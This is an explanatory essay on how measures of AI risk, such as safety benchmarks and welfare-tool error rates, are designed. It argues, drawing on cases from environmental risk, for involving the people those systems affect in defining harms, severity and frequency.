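# Developing measures of AI risk with the people affected

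## What a measure of AI risk is and who usually designs it

A measure of AI risk is a procedure that yields a number or a grade for the danger an AI system poses to people. The systems range from software that scores loan applicants or selects benefit claims for checking to chatbots and image generators that anyone can use in a browser. Regulators use the results to decide which systems need closer oversight, companies use them to decide whether a model is ready for release, and buyers use them to compare products. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) notes that policymakers and customers generally rely on the results developers publish instead of running their own tests, and that regulators applying Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act use benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risks.

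Researchers and engineers design most of these measures. The people a system could hurt rarely take part, although they may know things about the harm that the designers don't. These people include, for example, a claimant whose payments stop or a disabled user who gets condescending replies from a chatbot. Researchers in AI ethics, human–computer interaction and public policy now study whether and how they should take part.

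### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as lost money, injury, distress, a missed opportunity or demeaning treatment. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) defines the harms of algorithmic systems as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world", which locates the harm in a person's life rather than in the software.

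A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term from safety engineering, along with "attribute" and "criterion". An attribute is a property of the system that an observer can check, and a criterion is the threshold between its acceptable and unacceptable values. Once an attribute crosses that threshold, the system is in a hazardous state, even if nobody is harmed. For example, it is a hazard if a welfare office's software wrongly flags immigrants three times as often as other applicants. Harm occurs if one of those immigrants then can't pay the rent and loses their flat.

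Risk combines harm with chance. The standard way to write it is as a sum over harms of likelihood times severity:

$$R = \sum_{h} p_h \times s_h$$

Here $h$ runs over the harms on somebody's list, $p_h$ is the likelihood of harm $h$ over some period, and $s_h$ is its severity. A rare catastrophe can outweigh a common nuisance. (The total leaves out who bears the risk: a small loss spread over a whole city and a ruinous loss to a few families can come to the same figure.)

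The system-safety researcher Roel Dobbe doubts that the formula suits AI. He argues that AI failures arise from interactions between software, staff and institutions, which estimating failure rates part by part misses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reply that the same is true of nuclear plants and aircraft, where engineers treat the estimate as a rough guide to orders of magnitude and add safety margins. This answers the objection that AI is a special case, but leaves open whether anyone has good enough numbers to put into the formula.

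Many harms from AI are hard to measure because they are abstract. Unfair treatment, for example, is a construct, something a measure should capture but nobody can observe directly. Evaluators therefore choose a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct, and a metric, the formula that turns observations into a score. A benchmark is a fixed test that combines these so that evaluators can compare the scores of many models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task plus a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the answer key. In a typical safety benchmark, the construct is harmlessness, the task is a list of dangerous requests,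 and the metric is the share that the model refuses.

Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the construct. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found evidence for construct validity in only 53.4% of the papers. Most papers defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment (making models behave as people intend) often had a contested target such as "harmlessness".

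### Four questions behind every number

Anyone who builds a risk measure has to settle four questions, which correspond to parts of the formula:

- Which harms count? This fixes the list that $h$ runs over.
- What observable result counts as a failure? This fixes the event that evaluators look for.
- How bad is each harm? This sets $s_h$.
- How often does it happen? This sets $p_h$.

Designers answer each of these questions even if they never think about it. Reporting a plain failure rate treats every failure as equally severe. Writing a hundred test questions for each category of harm and averaging the results treats the categories as equally common, though real requests differ in frequency by orders of magnitude. Yu and colleagues propose weighting failure rates by real-world prevalence for this reason.

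The frequency question is the easiest to get wrong without noticing. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, suggest that evaluators state every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For example, they might measure the prevalence (amount) of stereotyping (concept) in the replies (instances) that a search assistant gives to its current American users (population). The choice of population matters a lot. Companies often test models by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output. A sample of red-team conversations will greatly overstate how often ordinary users encounter stereotypes.

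### From an idea to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for concepts whose meaning people dispute. The adapted framework helps show where in the process a designer answers each question.

The framework has four levels. The first is the background concept, the full range of meanings people attach to a word. Systematization narrows this to a systematized concept, which is one explicit definition tied to things an observer could see. Operationalization turns the definition into measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules and aggregation procedures. Application runs the instruments on data to produce measurements. In the last step, interrogation, evaluators go back and ask whether the measurements, instruments and definition are any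 good, and revise them.

Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as an example. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematize it, they choose some groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and use research in social psychology and linguistics to identify demeaning patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in a reply is an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text. Operationalizing this includes deciding who counts the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost least.

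Machine learning teams tend to build a test for a concept without first defining the concept. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. The tests' makers supplied only a general description of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalization about a group counts as one.

The framework also applies to decision systems. Suppose a welfare office uses a tool to flag applicants for investigation and withholds payment until the investigation ends. Two evaluators with the same concern about the tool arrive at different numbers.

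| Level | First evaluator: error rate | Second evaluator: weeks without income |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Harm from wrongful suspicion, in every sense people give it | The same |
| Systematized concept | A wrong decision: the tool flags an honest applicant or passes a fraudulent one | Loss of livelihood: an entitled applicant gets no payment while officials investigate |
| Instrument | Compare flags with investigators' findings in past cases; divide errors by cases | Match flags to payment records after launch; phone applicants to check gaps; add up unpaid weeks |
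| Measurement | Errors per 100 applicants | Unpaid weeks per 10,000 applicants |

The choice of measure can change which tool looks better. Suppose tool A screens 10,000 applicants, wrongly flags 400 people and misses 200 frauds, an error rate of 6%. The office clears each wrongly flagged person in two weeks, so together they go 800 weeks without income. Tool B screens the same number of applicants, wrongly flags 300 people and misses 100 frauds, an error rate of 4%. But its flags carry no explanation, so applicants can't tell which papers to send, and each case takes eight weeks. Tool B has the lower error rate, but the people it wrongly flags go 2,400 weeks without income in total, three times as many as with tool A.

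An evaluator can easily compute the error rate from old files before the tool affects anybody, whereas counting unpaid weeks means launching the tool and following people up. But the error rate gives a missed fraud and a wrongful flag the same weight, and it measures only the software's output, not the delay that does the harm. The count of unpaid weeks is a proxy too. It treats a week without pay as the same loss for someone with savings and someone without, and it omits the humiliation of being under suspicion. Somebody also has to decide whether a half payment counts and whether to include the children of an applicant who did cheat, and these are not technical decisions.

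### Ways to tell whether a measure is any good

Social scientists have several tests of validity, and three matter most here.

A measure has content validity if its definition covers the most important aspects of the background concept and its instruments match that definition. Claimants could argue that the error rate falls short here because its definition doesn't mention the missed rent, which is the main thing that happens to them. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues imagine disabled people objecting that the list of patterns leaves out the familiar one of calling them "inspirational". A linguist working from the literature could easily miss this pattern.

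A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other, already validated measures of the same or a similar thing. For the welfare tool, unpaid weeks should roughly rise and fall with rent arrears among the people it flags. AI benchmarks often have poor convergent validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models similarly. After they dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems, tests of capability mostly agreed. Tests of safety concepts such as bias and refusal often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. The similarity of two benchmarks' rankings was predicted better by whether both used a language model to grade the answers than by whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

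One example from that study shows how a bias score can partly reflect reasoning ability. BBQ is a set of questions about social situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. Desai and colleagues are careful about interpreting the weak agreement among safety tests in general, though. It may mean that the tests are poor or that a word like "bias" covers several different things, each of which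 deserves its own test. Correlations can't settle which is true; that requires going back to the definition.

Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a measure. Wallach and colleagues note that if a company suppresses whatever scores high on a measure of demeaning text, it may block text that members of the groups it demeans want, for instance when they ask a chatbot for help writing about their own experience of abuse. In the welfare office, a manager with a target for unpaid weeks could meet it by refusing doubtful claims outright, if the office stops counting weeks once it decides a claim.

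### What AI safety benchmarks measure today

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, and their results can be compared with the four questions. They searched the main conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, plus preprints, for papers with "benchmark" and a safety-related word in the title or abstract. They discarded papers that didn't introduce a safety benchmark in English-language work and read the rest in batches, recording which risks each benchmark tested, how it scored them and what justification was given for its link to the real world. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns, but the team continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked the coding of every benchmark.

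Most of the benchmarks (170, or 81%) tested only predefined, known risks with fixed triggers, such as templates for eliciting bias or a set list of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's refusals). Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that researchers already expected. Five covered problems well documented in other fields but neglected in safety testing, and two looked for behavior nobody had predicted. Benchmarks in the first group are unlikely to detect a harm that their designers have never heard of, even if its victims know it well.

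Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity. The other 174 effectively treated all failures as equally severe, which makes the severity term in the risk formula a constant. Of the 36, only 14 gave a principled reason for their levels, based on earlier research, industry standards or company usage policies. In the other 22, the levels came from the designers' own judgment or from a language model, or no reason was given. Yu and colleagues show that grading severity is feasible by doing it in a small benchmark of chatbots' replies to teenagers in distress.

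Many papers present the failure rate on their own prompts as a probability of harm. Yu and colleagues prefer the term "observed frequency", since the prompts are not a sample of real use. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model answers a single message with no surrounding conversation. Yu and colleagues also describe how one proxy can stand in for another. The designer reduces harm to a set of scenarios and then reduces the scenarios to a score, so a company that halves its toxicity score doesn't know whether it has halved anyone's exposure to harm.

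They describe their exact counts as indications of trends. The sample stopped at saturation and wasn't random, so the 81% could easily be a few points off, but the imbalance is far too large for that to matter. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, reports a further difficulty that can't be seen in survey percentages. In a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, the same label, such as "safety score", often covers different judges, different ways of combining results and different assumptions about who is attacking the system.

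### How far the measures sit from the harm

Rismani and colleagues collected a wider set of measures, including those for decision systems. The set came from 257 computing papers that proposed ways to check an AI system against ethical principles such as fairness or privacy. Nearly half (46.4%) concerned fairness. For each of the 791 measures, they identified which part of the system it examines, which hazard it signals and which of Shelby and colleagues' five types of harm that hazard could cause.

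| Type of harm | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Loss of privacy, control or well-being | 231 (29.2%) |
| Social system | Damage at the scale of society | 205 (25.9%) |
| Allocative | Loss of money, resources or opportunities | 198 (25.0%) |
| Representational | Portrayals that reinforce unjust hierarchies | 104 (13.1%) |
| Quality of service | A system that works worse for some groups | 53 (6.7%) |

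The measures seem reasonably spread across categories of harm, but there are gaps within the categories. Every measure of social-system harm dealt with either poor information or environmental damage, and none with cultural, economic or political effects. No measure of interpersonal harm addressed violence that technology makes easier, such as stalking. Most measures examined the model (57.3%) or its output (42.6%), some examined both, and very few examined the whole system.

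Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to a harm that users later experienced. Almost all of the measures therefore capture hazard at best. A measure of hazard can still be useful, but it needs a threshold that signals when the hazard is too high. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion, and few of those papers discussed where to set the threshold. None of the papers discussed using its measure for long-term monitoring, though many harms build up slowly. In the welfare example, the error rate measures only the tool's output, so it misses the eight-week delay, which arises in the interaction between the tool, the office and the applicant. Hardly anyone in this literature studied such interactions.

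The database search ended in August 2023, so it found few measures for today's chatbots. Shelby and colleagues built the five harm types from 172 articles and frameworks, mostly computing research, not from asking people what had happened to them. The table therefore has no row for harms missing from that literature.

### Who makes the decisions

A fairly narrow group of people designs AI safety tests. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Teams wholly from universities and non-profits made 47.9% of them, wholly industrial teams made 20.8%, and mixed teams made the rest. About half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who wrote the accompanying papers, so the list of harms in those datasets is often whatever a few researchers thought of. Of the 144 datasets, 78.5%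 were in English only. The share is even higher in Solanke's later catalogue, at 165 of 195. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) reports that AI experts or outside regulators have chosen the fairness criteria for decision systems.

Commercial priorities shape what companies measure. Reuel and colleagues graded how thoroughly 186 reports that developers issued with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly independent, covered seven kinds of social impact. Scores ran from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). The developers averaged 0.77 and the independent evaluators 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the search method, since the researchers looked for independent studies topic by topic and so found ones with something to report. But their interviews also suggest that commercial priorities matter. One developer said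 that social impact evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

The best figures on who gets a say come from a survey of 130 AI practitioners in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). About a third (32%) said their system affected people who don't use it, and 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, and 4% had involved them. Respondents most often said that the developers (44%), top executives (35%) and in-house lawyers (35%) decided how far to involve outsiders. When outsiders did take part, they usually tried out a prototype or tested usability after the main decisions had been made. The survey used a convenience sample and asked about AI development in general, but there is little reason to think that outsiders have more say in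 designing a metric than in designing the product.

Designers have a practical reason to limit who takes part. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who described how hard it is to get raters to agree on what is unsafe. Including more kinds of raters will usually increase disagreement, which may be noise or useful information depending on what the measure is for.

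### Where affected people could enter the process

Systematization, the step that produces a written definition of what a measure should capture, is the natural place to start involving the people affected. Wallach and colleagues argue that keeping this definition separate from the code lets people debate it without having to read a classifier or a scoring script. Welfare claimants, for example, don't need statistics to say that the harm is the weeks they went without payment, or that the list of harms should include the effect on their children.

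They could also help build the instruments. Members of a group can label outputs, as in the example of demeaning text, or write the scoring guide itself. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes work with three communities on rubrics for judging AI pictures of cultural artifacts, and reports that applying such rubrics automatically remains an open problem. Affected people could help set severity weights, because someone who has gone without income can speak to how much worse eight weeks without it is than two. They could also help measure how often harm occurs, because they know of harms that records miss. A payment record shows when the money stopped, but only the applicant knows about the loan she took out to get through the month.

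Anyone can interrogate a measure, at least in the simplest sense of asking whether it looks reasonable. Yu and colleagues recommend asking affected communities whether a benchmark's scenarios match harms they actually experience, and they rate this among the most laborious items on their checklist. They rate stating whose values lie behind the judgments of harm as easy. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting on AI tests, has a place for that kind of disclosure: who built the evaluation, whom it affects, and whom the builders consulted, though builders who consulted nobody could still complete it honestly.

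Wallach and colleagues warn that members of a group may feel excluded if evaluators ask for their views only at the checking stage, after they have settled the definition. A serious objection at that stage also takes a lot of work to address, because a new definition means writing new guidelines, retraining the annotators and measuring again.

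## Reasons for involving affected people, and the objections

Involving affected people takes time and can force designers to redo finished work. Supporters usually give one of three reasons for doing it: affected people know about harms that designers miss, people who bear a risk have a right to a say in how others define it, and people are more likely to trust and use a measure they helped to make. These arguments are separate, since someone who denies the right may still want the information, and people would still have the right even if they had nothing new to report. Much of the evidence comes from environmental risk, where officials and residents were arguing over measurements long before chatbots became a concern.

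### Affected people know about harms that designers miss

This argument assumes that a measure misses whatever its designers leave out, that affected people know about some of those things, and that they will report them if asked. Few people dispute the first point, so the debate is over what affected people know and whether they will report it.

The best-known case involves hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on interviews with them after the Chernobyl reactor accident. In May 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium onto their pastures. Officials first said it would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas. Scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. The scientists had relied on studies of alkaline clay soils, which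 bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. Upland soils are acid and peaty, and caesium stays mobile in them, so it kept passing from the soil into the grass and then into the lambs.

The farmers knew about sheep. Scientists fenced sheep into plots spread with different amounts of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, to test whether it would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming open land and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. The farmers knew that the flocks would strip the valleys' scarce grass in days, which would affect the next year's breeding.

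This case is limited evidence for involving affected people. The farmers didn't spot the mistake about the soil. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government at the time, so consulting a wider range of experts might have been enough to catch the mistake. Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, but scientists flatly denied this. Officials later admitted that only about half of it came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers were partly right, though their evidence ranged from official maps to the way steam from the cooling towers drifted onto the hills. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a skeptical book review in Times Higher Education, dwells on local people's difficulty with science but accepts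 that the scientists ignored the farmers' advice about the experiment.

Residents' knowledge changed a risk estimate in Brooklyn. Corburn (2002), in *Combining community-based research and local knowledge to confront asthma and subsistence-fishing hazards*, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to estimate how much toxic contamination people in the Greenpoint/Williamsburg neighborhood took in through air, food and water. For food, the agency assumed a default "urban diet", but residents objected at public meetings that many local people lived on fish from the East River. The agency had never heard of this, and nobody had figures on it.

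The Watchperson Project, a neighborhood group, adapted questionnaires from the EPA and sent volunteers to two piers, where they interviewed more than 200 anglers. Many of the anglers were immigrants who would probably not have talked to officials. They caught an average of 57 fish a week, and each member of their families ate nine or ten. The EPA combined these figures with tests of contaminants in the fish. In every scenario, the estimated lifetime cancer risk for adult anglers exceeded 1 in 10,000, while the level the agency considers acceptable is 1 in a million. For those who ate the most fish, the estimated risk was about 1 in 24, assuming average contamination. The residents couldn't have done the toxicology themselves, but they supplied data on exposure that the agency's analysts hadn't thought to ask for.

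Affected people may also notice when a measure no longer matches what happens. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments in the 2000s. According to official figures, staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported waits that short. Some hospitals had responded to the targets by making patients wait in ambulances queued outside. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 21 percentage points is a good reason to check how the hospitals measured waiting times.

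*Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that such cases have become favored sites for studying public discontent with experts, which suggests a selection problem. They also cluster in Cumbria. In *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic*, an interviewee there describes officials searching by helicopter for half a million sheep that weren't there, because they were using counts from a different month, when lambs swell the flocks. Researchers have less reason to write up a trial that went ahead against farmers' advice and worked. The cases therefore can't show how often local knowledge beats expert knowledge, but they do show that it sometimes fills an important gap, and designers can't tell in advance whether it will in their case. Asking a few residents about their diet is a small burden compared with the harm of missing a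 cancer risk of 1 in 24.

### Blind spots among AI experts

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the AI risks that developers name, those that researchers name and the harms reported in the news. The developers' risks came from model cards, the documentation that accompanies models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of about 460,000 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were just the unfilled template. The remaining sections contained 37,401 mentions of risk. The researchers' risks came from the MIT Risk Repository, which collects 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The harms came from the AI Incident Database, which then held 869 incidents drawn from media reports. The team sorted all of these into the same seven categories, mostly with a language model.

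Malicious use, such as fraud and deepfake scams, made up 4% of the developers' mentions, 17% of the researchers' risks and over 22% of the incidents. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of developers' mentions but only 27% of incidents. Because these are shares of a total, they show only that developers' attention is spread differently from the incidents, not that developers worry too much about bias. The incidents are also just the ones that journalists reported. A deepfake scam makes a better news story than a slow decline in the quality of jobs, which may be part of why socioeconomic and environmental harms account for 18% of researchers' risks but only 4% of incidents.

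The comparison shows that experts miss some risks, but not that affected communities would notice them, because none of the three sources records what communities think, as Rao and colleagues point out. To test that, researchers would have to collect a fourth list from affected people and check whether it matched the incidents any better. It might not, since someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never find out that AI produced it.

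### Harms that people can't see or don't report

People can't always detect a harm from their own experience. One example is the welfare software that wrongly flags immigrants three times as often as other applicants. If it wrongly flagged both groups at the same lower rate, two-thirds of the immigrants it wrongly flags would be spared, but none of them can tell whether they are in that two-thirds, since everyone flagged gets the same letter. An evaluator could interview all of them and never hear about discrimination.

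This is a sound objection to relying on individual testimony, but groups can do better by pooling what they know. In the same part of Brooklyn, a community organization called El Puente ran door-to-door health surveys with help from epidemiologists. One survey found that women over 45 had about as much asthma as children, which was surprising because researchers usually expect children to be the most vulnerable. No woman could have noticed this pattern from her own symptoms alone. When El Puente took the result to residents' meetings, women explained that they typically worked in laundries, dry cleaners, nail salons and textile factories, where fumes and dust could make asthma worse. Corburn treats this as a possible cause that hasn't been proven. Finding such a pattern in a decision system also requires figures on people outside the group, which often only the office or company that runs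 the system has.

Another objection is that people can get used to a harm and stop reporting it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been deprived often adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they are doing. Britain's sheep restrictions lasted 26 years, long enough for this to happen. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that some younger farmers, who had grown up with the controls, saw them as a "necessary evil". That might be adaptation or just good judgment, since they thought testing kept customers confident. A survey of working farmers would have missed the many farmers' children who had become joiners, electricians or chefs, partly because of the difficulties their parents had faced.

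People also keep quiet about things they haven't got used to. The farmers Wynne studied wouldn't voice their suspicions of Sellafield in media interviews, partly because relatives and neighbors worked there. He thinks an ordinary attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows".

Evaluators can reduce both problems by asking what happened instead of how people feel about it. A claimant who has given up complaining can still say how many weeks she went without payment. Evaluators can also interview people in private and look for those who have left. But if someone has never known anything better, an outsider who can make comparisons may see the harm more clearly than that person does.

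### People who bear a risk have a right to a say

Even if designers already knew everything that affected people could tell them, there would still be an argument for involving those people. It begins with the claim that facts alone can't settle how to measure a risk. In *Science, Values, and Risk*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) give the example of coal mining, which between 1950 and 1970 became much safer when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by accidental deaths per employee.

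Coal mining can become safer by one measure and more dangerous by another when fewer miners dig the same amount of coal. In a hypothetical mine, 1,000 miners dig a million tons a year and two of them die. The owners then bring in machines, and 400 miners dig the same amount and one dies. Deaths per million tons fall from 2 to 1, but deaths per thousand miners rise from 2 to 2.5. Kunreuther and Slovic suggest that deaths per ton is the more appropriate measure for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, while a labor leader may reasonably care more about deaths per thousand employees.

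The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose a company cuts harmful replies from 3 per million messages to 2, while the average user goes from 1,000 messages a year to 2,000. The company can truthfully report that the rate of harmful replies per message has fallen by a third, even though the average user now receives a third more of them each year.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, argued that defining risk is an exercise of power. Different definitions can make different options look safest, so whoever chooses the definition strongly influences which option is chosen. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, similarly argue that institutions with their own incentives write the lists of AI risks. In their view, treating risk as a property of the model gives responsibility for it to the labs and their technical evaluators, and sidelines questions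 of rights and accountability.

The argument for a right to take part also needs the premise that people who are subject to power should share in exercising it. This premise needs the most defense, since societies routinely let experts such as doctors exercise power without a vote. But a patient can refuse treatment or see another doctor, while a welfare claimant can't take her claim to another office. The argument is therefore strongest for people about whom a system makes decisions without their consent, and weaker for chatbot users who can easily switch products.

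Another objection is that elected governments already represent miners and claimants. They do, but voting every few years gives a claimant very little influence over whether an evaluator counts errors or weeks without income, and she has no vote in a software company. A better objection is that other people have a stake too. Taxpayers bear the cost of fraud, and households need coal, so claimants and miners are entitled to a share in the decision but not to sole control. Where two definitions both make sense, the obvious compromise is to publish both figures.

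### Do lay people get the probabilities wrong?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of letting public opinion steer decisions about risk, argues that ordinary people judge probabilities badly. They overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and when an outcome frightens them, they overlook how unlikely it is. Governments that follow public fear then spend money on small risks and neglect large ones, and people can die as a result.

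Kunreuther and Slovic favor participation but report evidence that fits this worry. In the years before they wrote, most of the EPA's budget went to hazardous waste, mainly because the public saw it as the most serious environmental threat. Experts considered hazards such as indoor air pollution more serious. US Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer wanted a small central group of experienced civil servants to make such decisions more consistent.

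One reply is that experts make some of the same mistakes. In an experiment that Kunreuther and Slovic describe, people imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Everyone got the same statistics, but some saw them as chances of surviving and others as chances of dying. The share choosing radiation was 44% with one wording and 18% with the other. The effect was as strong for physicians as for lay people. This shows that expertise doesn't protect people from framing, but not that lay people can estimate frequencies as well as an analyst with good records.

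A better reply is that some apparent mistakes about probability are judgments about severity. According to Kunreuther and Slovic, experts tend to equate risk with expected deaths per year, while the public also considers whether people chose the risk, whether they can control it and whether those who bear it also get the benefits. Someone who thinks imposing a risk on a child is worse than an adult accepting the same risk hasn't made a mistake about probability. Sunstein can agree with much of this, since he thinks governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual errors.

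It is unclear whether people can separate how bad a harm is from how likely it is in practice, because a frightened person may overestimate both. This is easier with risk measures than in ordinary politics, because the formula already treats likelihood and severity separately. Designers can ask claimants how bad it is to lose eight weeks' income without asking them how often it happens. Different groups will give different answers, but guessing on their behalf doesn't solve this, because outsiders often misjudge what claimants think.

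*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, proposed a way to combine the two kinds of judgment. It distinguished analysis, which uses rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions, from deliberation, in which people discuss and weigh an issue together. It recommended alternating between the two throughout an assessment, an approach it called the analytic-deliberative process. Officials, scientists and affected people first discuss what decision the assessment should inform, and which losses matter and to whom. Analysts then estimate those losses. The group discusses the estimates and their uncertainties, and may give the analysts new questions to answer.

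The committee reasoned that accurate answers to the wrong question don't help anyone make a decision. In Brooklyn, the EPA's first food model could have been perfectly accurate for people who ate the default diet and still useless to the anglers. However, alternating between analysis and discussion doesn't settle who makes the decision if the group still disagrees at the end.

### People trust and use measures they helped to make

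The remaining argument is practical. A measure does good only if people act on it, and they are more likely to trust it, and so to act on it, if they helped make it.

Distrust can keep an official risk estimate from having any effect. Kunreuther and Slovic report that in the 1980s, 28 of 34 proposals for solid-waste incinerators in California were cancelled or postponed, and only 6 of 81 applications for hazardous-waste facilities led to construction. Local communities opposed such facilities no matter how small experts said the risk was. Kunreuther and Slovic recommend letting a community investigate the plan, negotiate its terms and reject it, and they write that these principles have helped several siting efforts. But those powers give a community good reasons to be more cooperative even if it had no part in measuring the risk.

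The sheep farmers are a closer test because they helped with the measuring. When monitoring teams came to the farms to check live sheep, farmers assisted them and discussed the readings. Nisbet, who worked on some of the later research and consultation, reports that the farmers came to trust local officials, as well as scientists from a nearby institute who were open about what they didn't know. They still deeply mistrusted central government. The reassuring results probably also helped, since people may trust a measure that keeps proving right, whoever designed it. In 1989 inspectors tested more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses and found none above the legal limit.

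How the restrictions ended also counts against assuming that participation produces better measures. From 1986, officials had judged the danger by the amount of caesium in the meat, with a limit of 1,000 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram. For the first twenty years, participants in the process that involved the farmers overwhelmingly favored keeping this system. Then, prompted by new international guidance, the Food Standards Agency estimated the radiation dose to people who would eat the most affected lamb. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1, and the controls ended in June 2012. Experts produced this new measure, which was much closer to the harm that everyone cared about. The agency discussed it with farmers at a workshop and then held a public consultation, in which a few Welsh farmers worried that customers would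 misunderstand the change.

Taking part can also damage trust. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 53 people, about half of whom belonged to or spoke for communities that AI systems seriously affect. The participants' most frequent complaint was that academic incentives can lead to exploitation. They said that researchers get the funding, while community members serve the goals of someone else's proposal, sometimes without pay. They also complained of tokenism.

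A worse possibility is that people come to trust a measure they shouldn't. A company could invite claimants to a meeting, change nothing and then advertise its measure as community-approved. If trust were the only aim, the appearance of participation would work as well as real participation. So trust is a poor reason for sharing decisions unless one of the other arguments also applies.

### Which decisions to share

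Designers can learn what affected people know by asking them, but this only helps if they act on the answers. The EPA did so in Brooklyn, but in Cumbria the farmers told the scientists about the fences and it made no difference. The value of people's knowledge is therefore a reason to make sure designers can't ignore it, but only people's right to a say is a reason to share the decision itself with them.

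Both arguments apply to the choice of which harms to count. Affected people know about harms that aren't on the list, and leaving a harm off is a judgment about whose losses matter. The arguments also apply to the definition of failure, because claimants know what happens after the software flags someone, and deciding what counts as a failure is partly a question of values.

Both arguments support giving affected people a share in setting severity weights, because they know what a loss did to them and because comparing it with other losses is a question of values. They have a smaller part in estimating probability. Turning their reports into a rate takes a sound sample and often a comparison group, and their right to a say doesn't entitle them to decide a factual question. That right does cover the choice between deaths per ton and deaths per miner, since that isn't a factual question. Affected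 people should therefore help decide which frequency to estimate, and analysts should estimate it and show their method.

Building trust is a reason to involve people in the steps they most distrust. For the sheep farmers, those steps included taking the readings. If the only reasons for involving the farmers had been their knowledge or their rights, nobody would have thought to share this technical job with them.

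## Who counts as affected and who can speak for them

Designers who want to share decisions about a measure need to know whom to include. Even a simple welfare tool affects several groups of people. Caseworkers use it, and applicants are its decision subjects, the people it makes or informs decisions about. An applicant's children never use the software, but they suffer when her payments stop. Other workers may have labeled the old case files that the developers used to build the tool.

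These people know different things and have different amounts to lose. A caseworker may notice that the tool flags odd cases, but her income doesn't depend on whether the tool is right. With a chatbot, the person harmed is often the user, but the victim of a scam written with a chatbot may never have used one.
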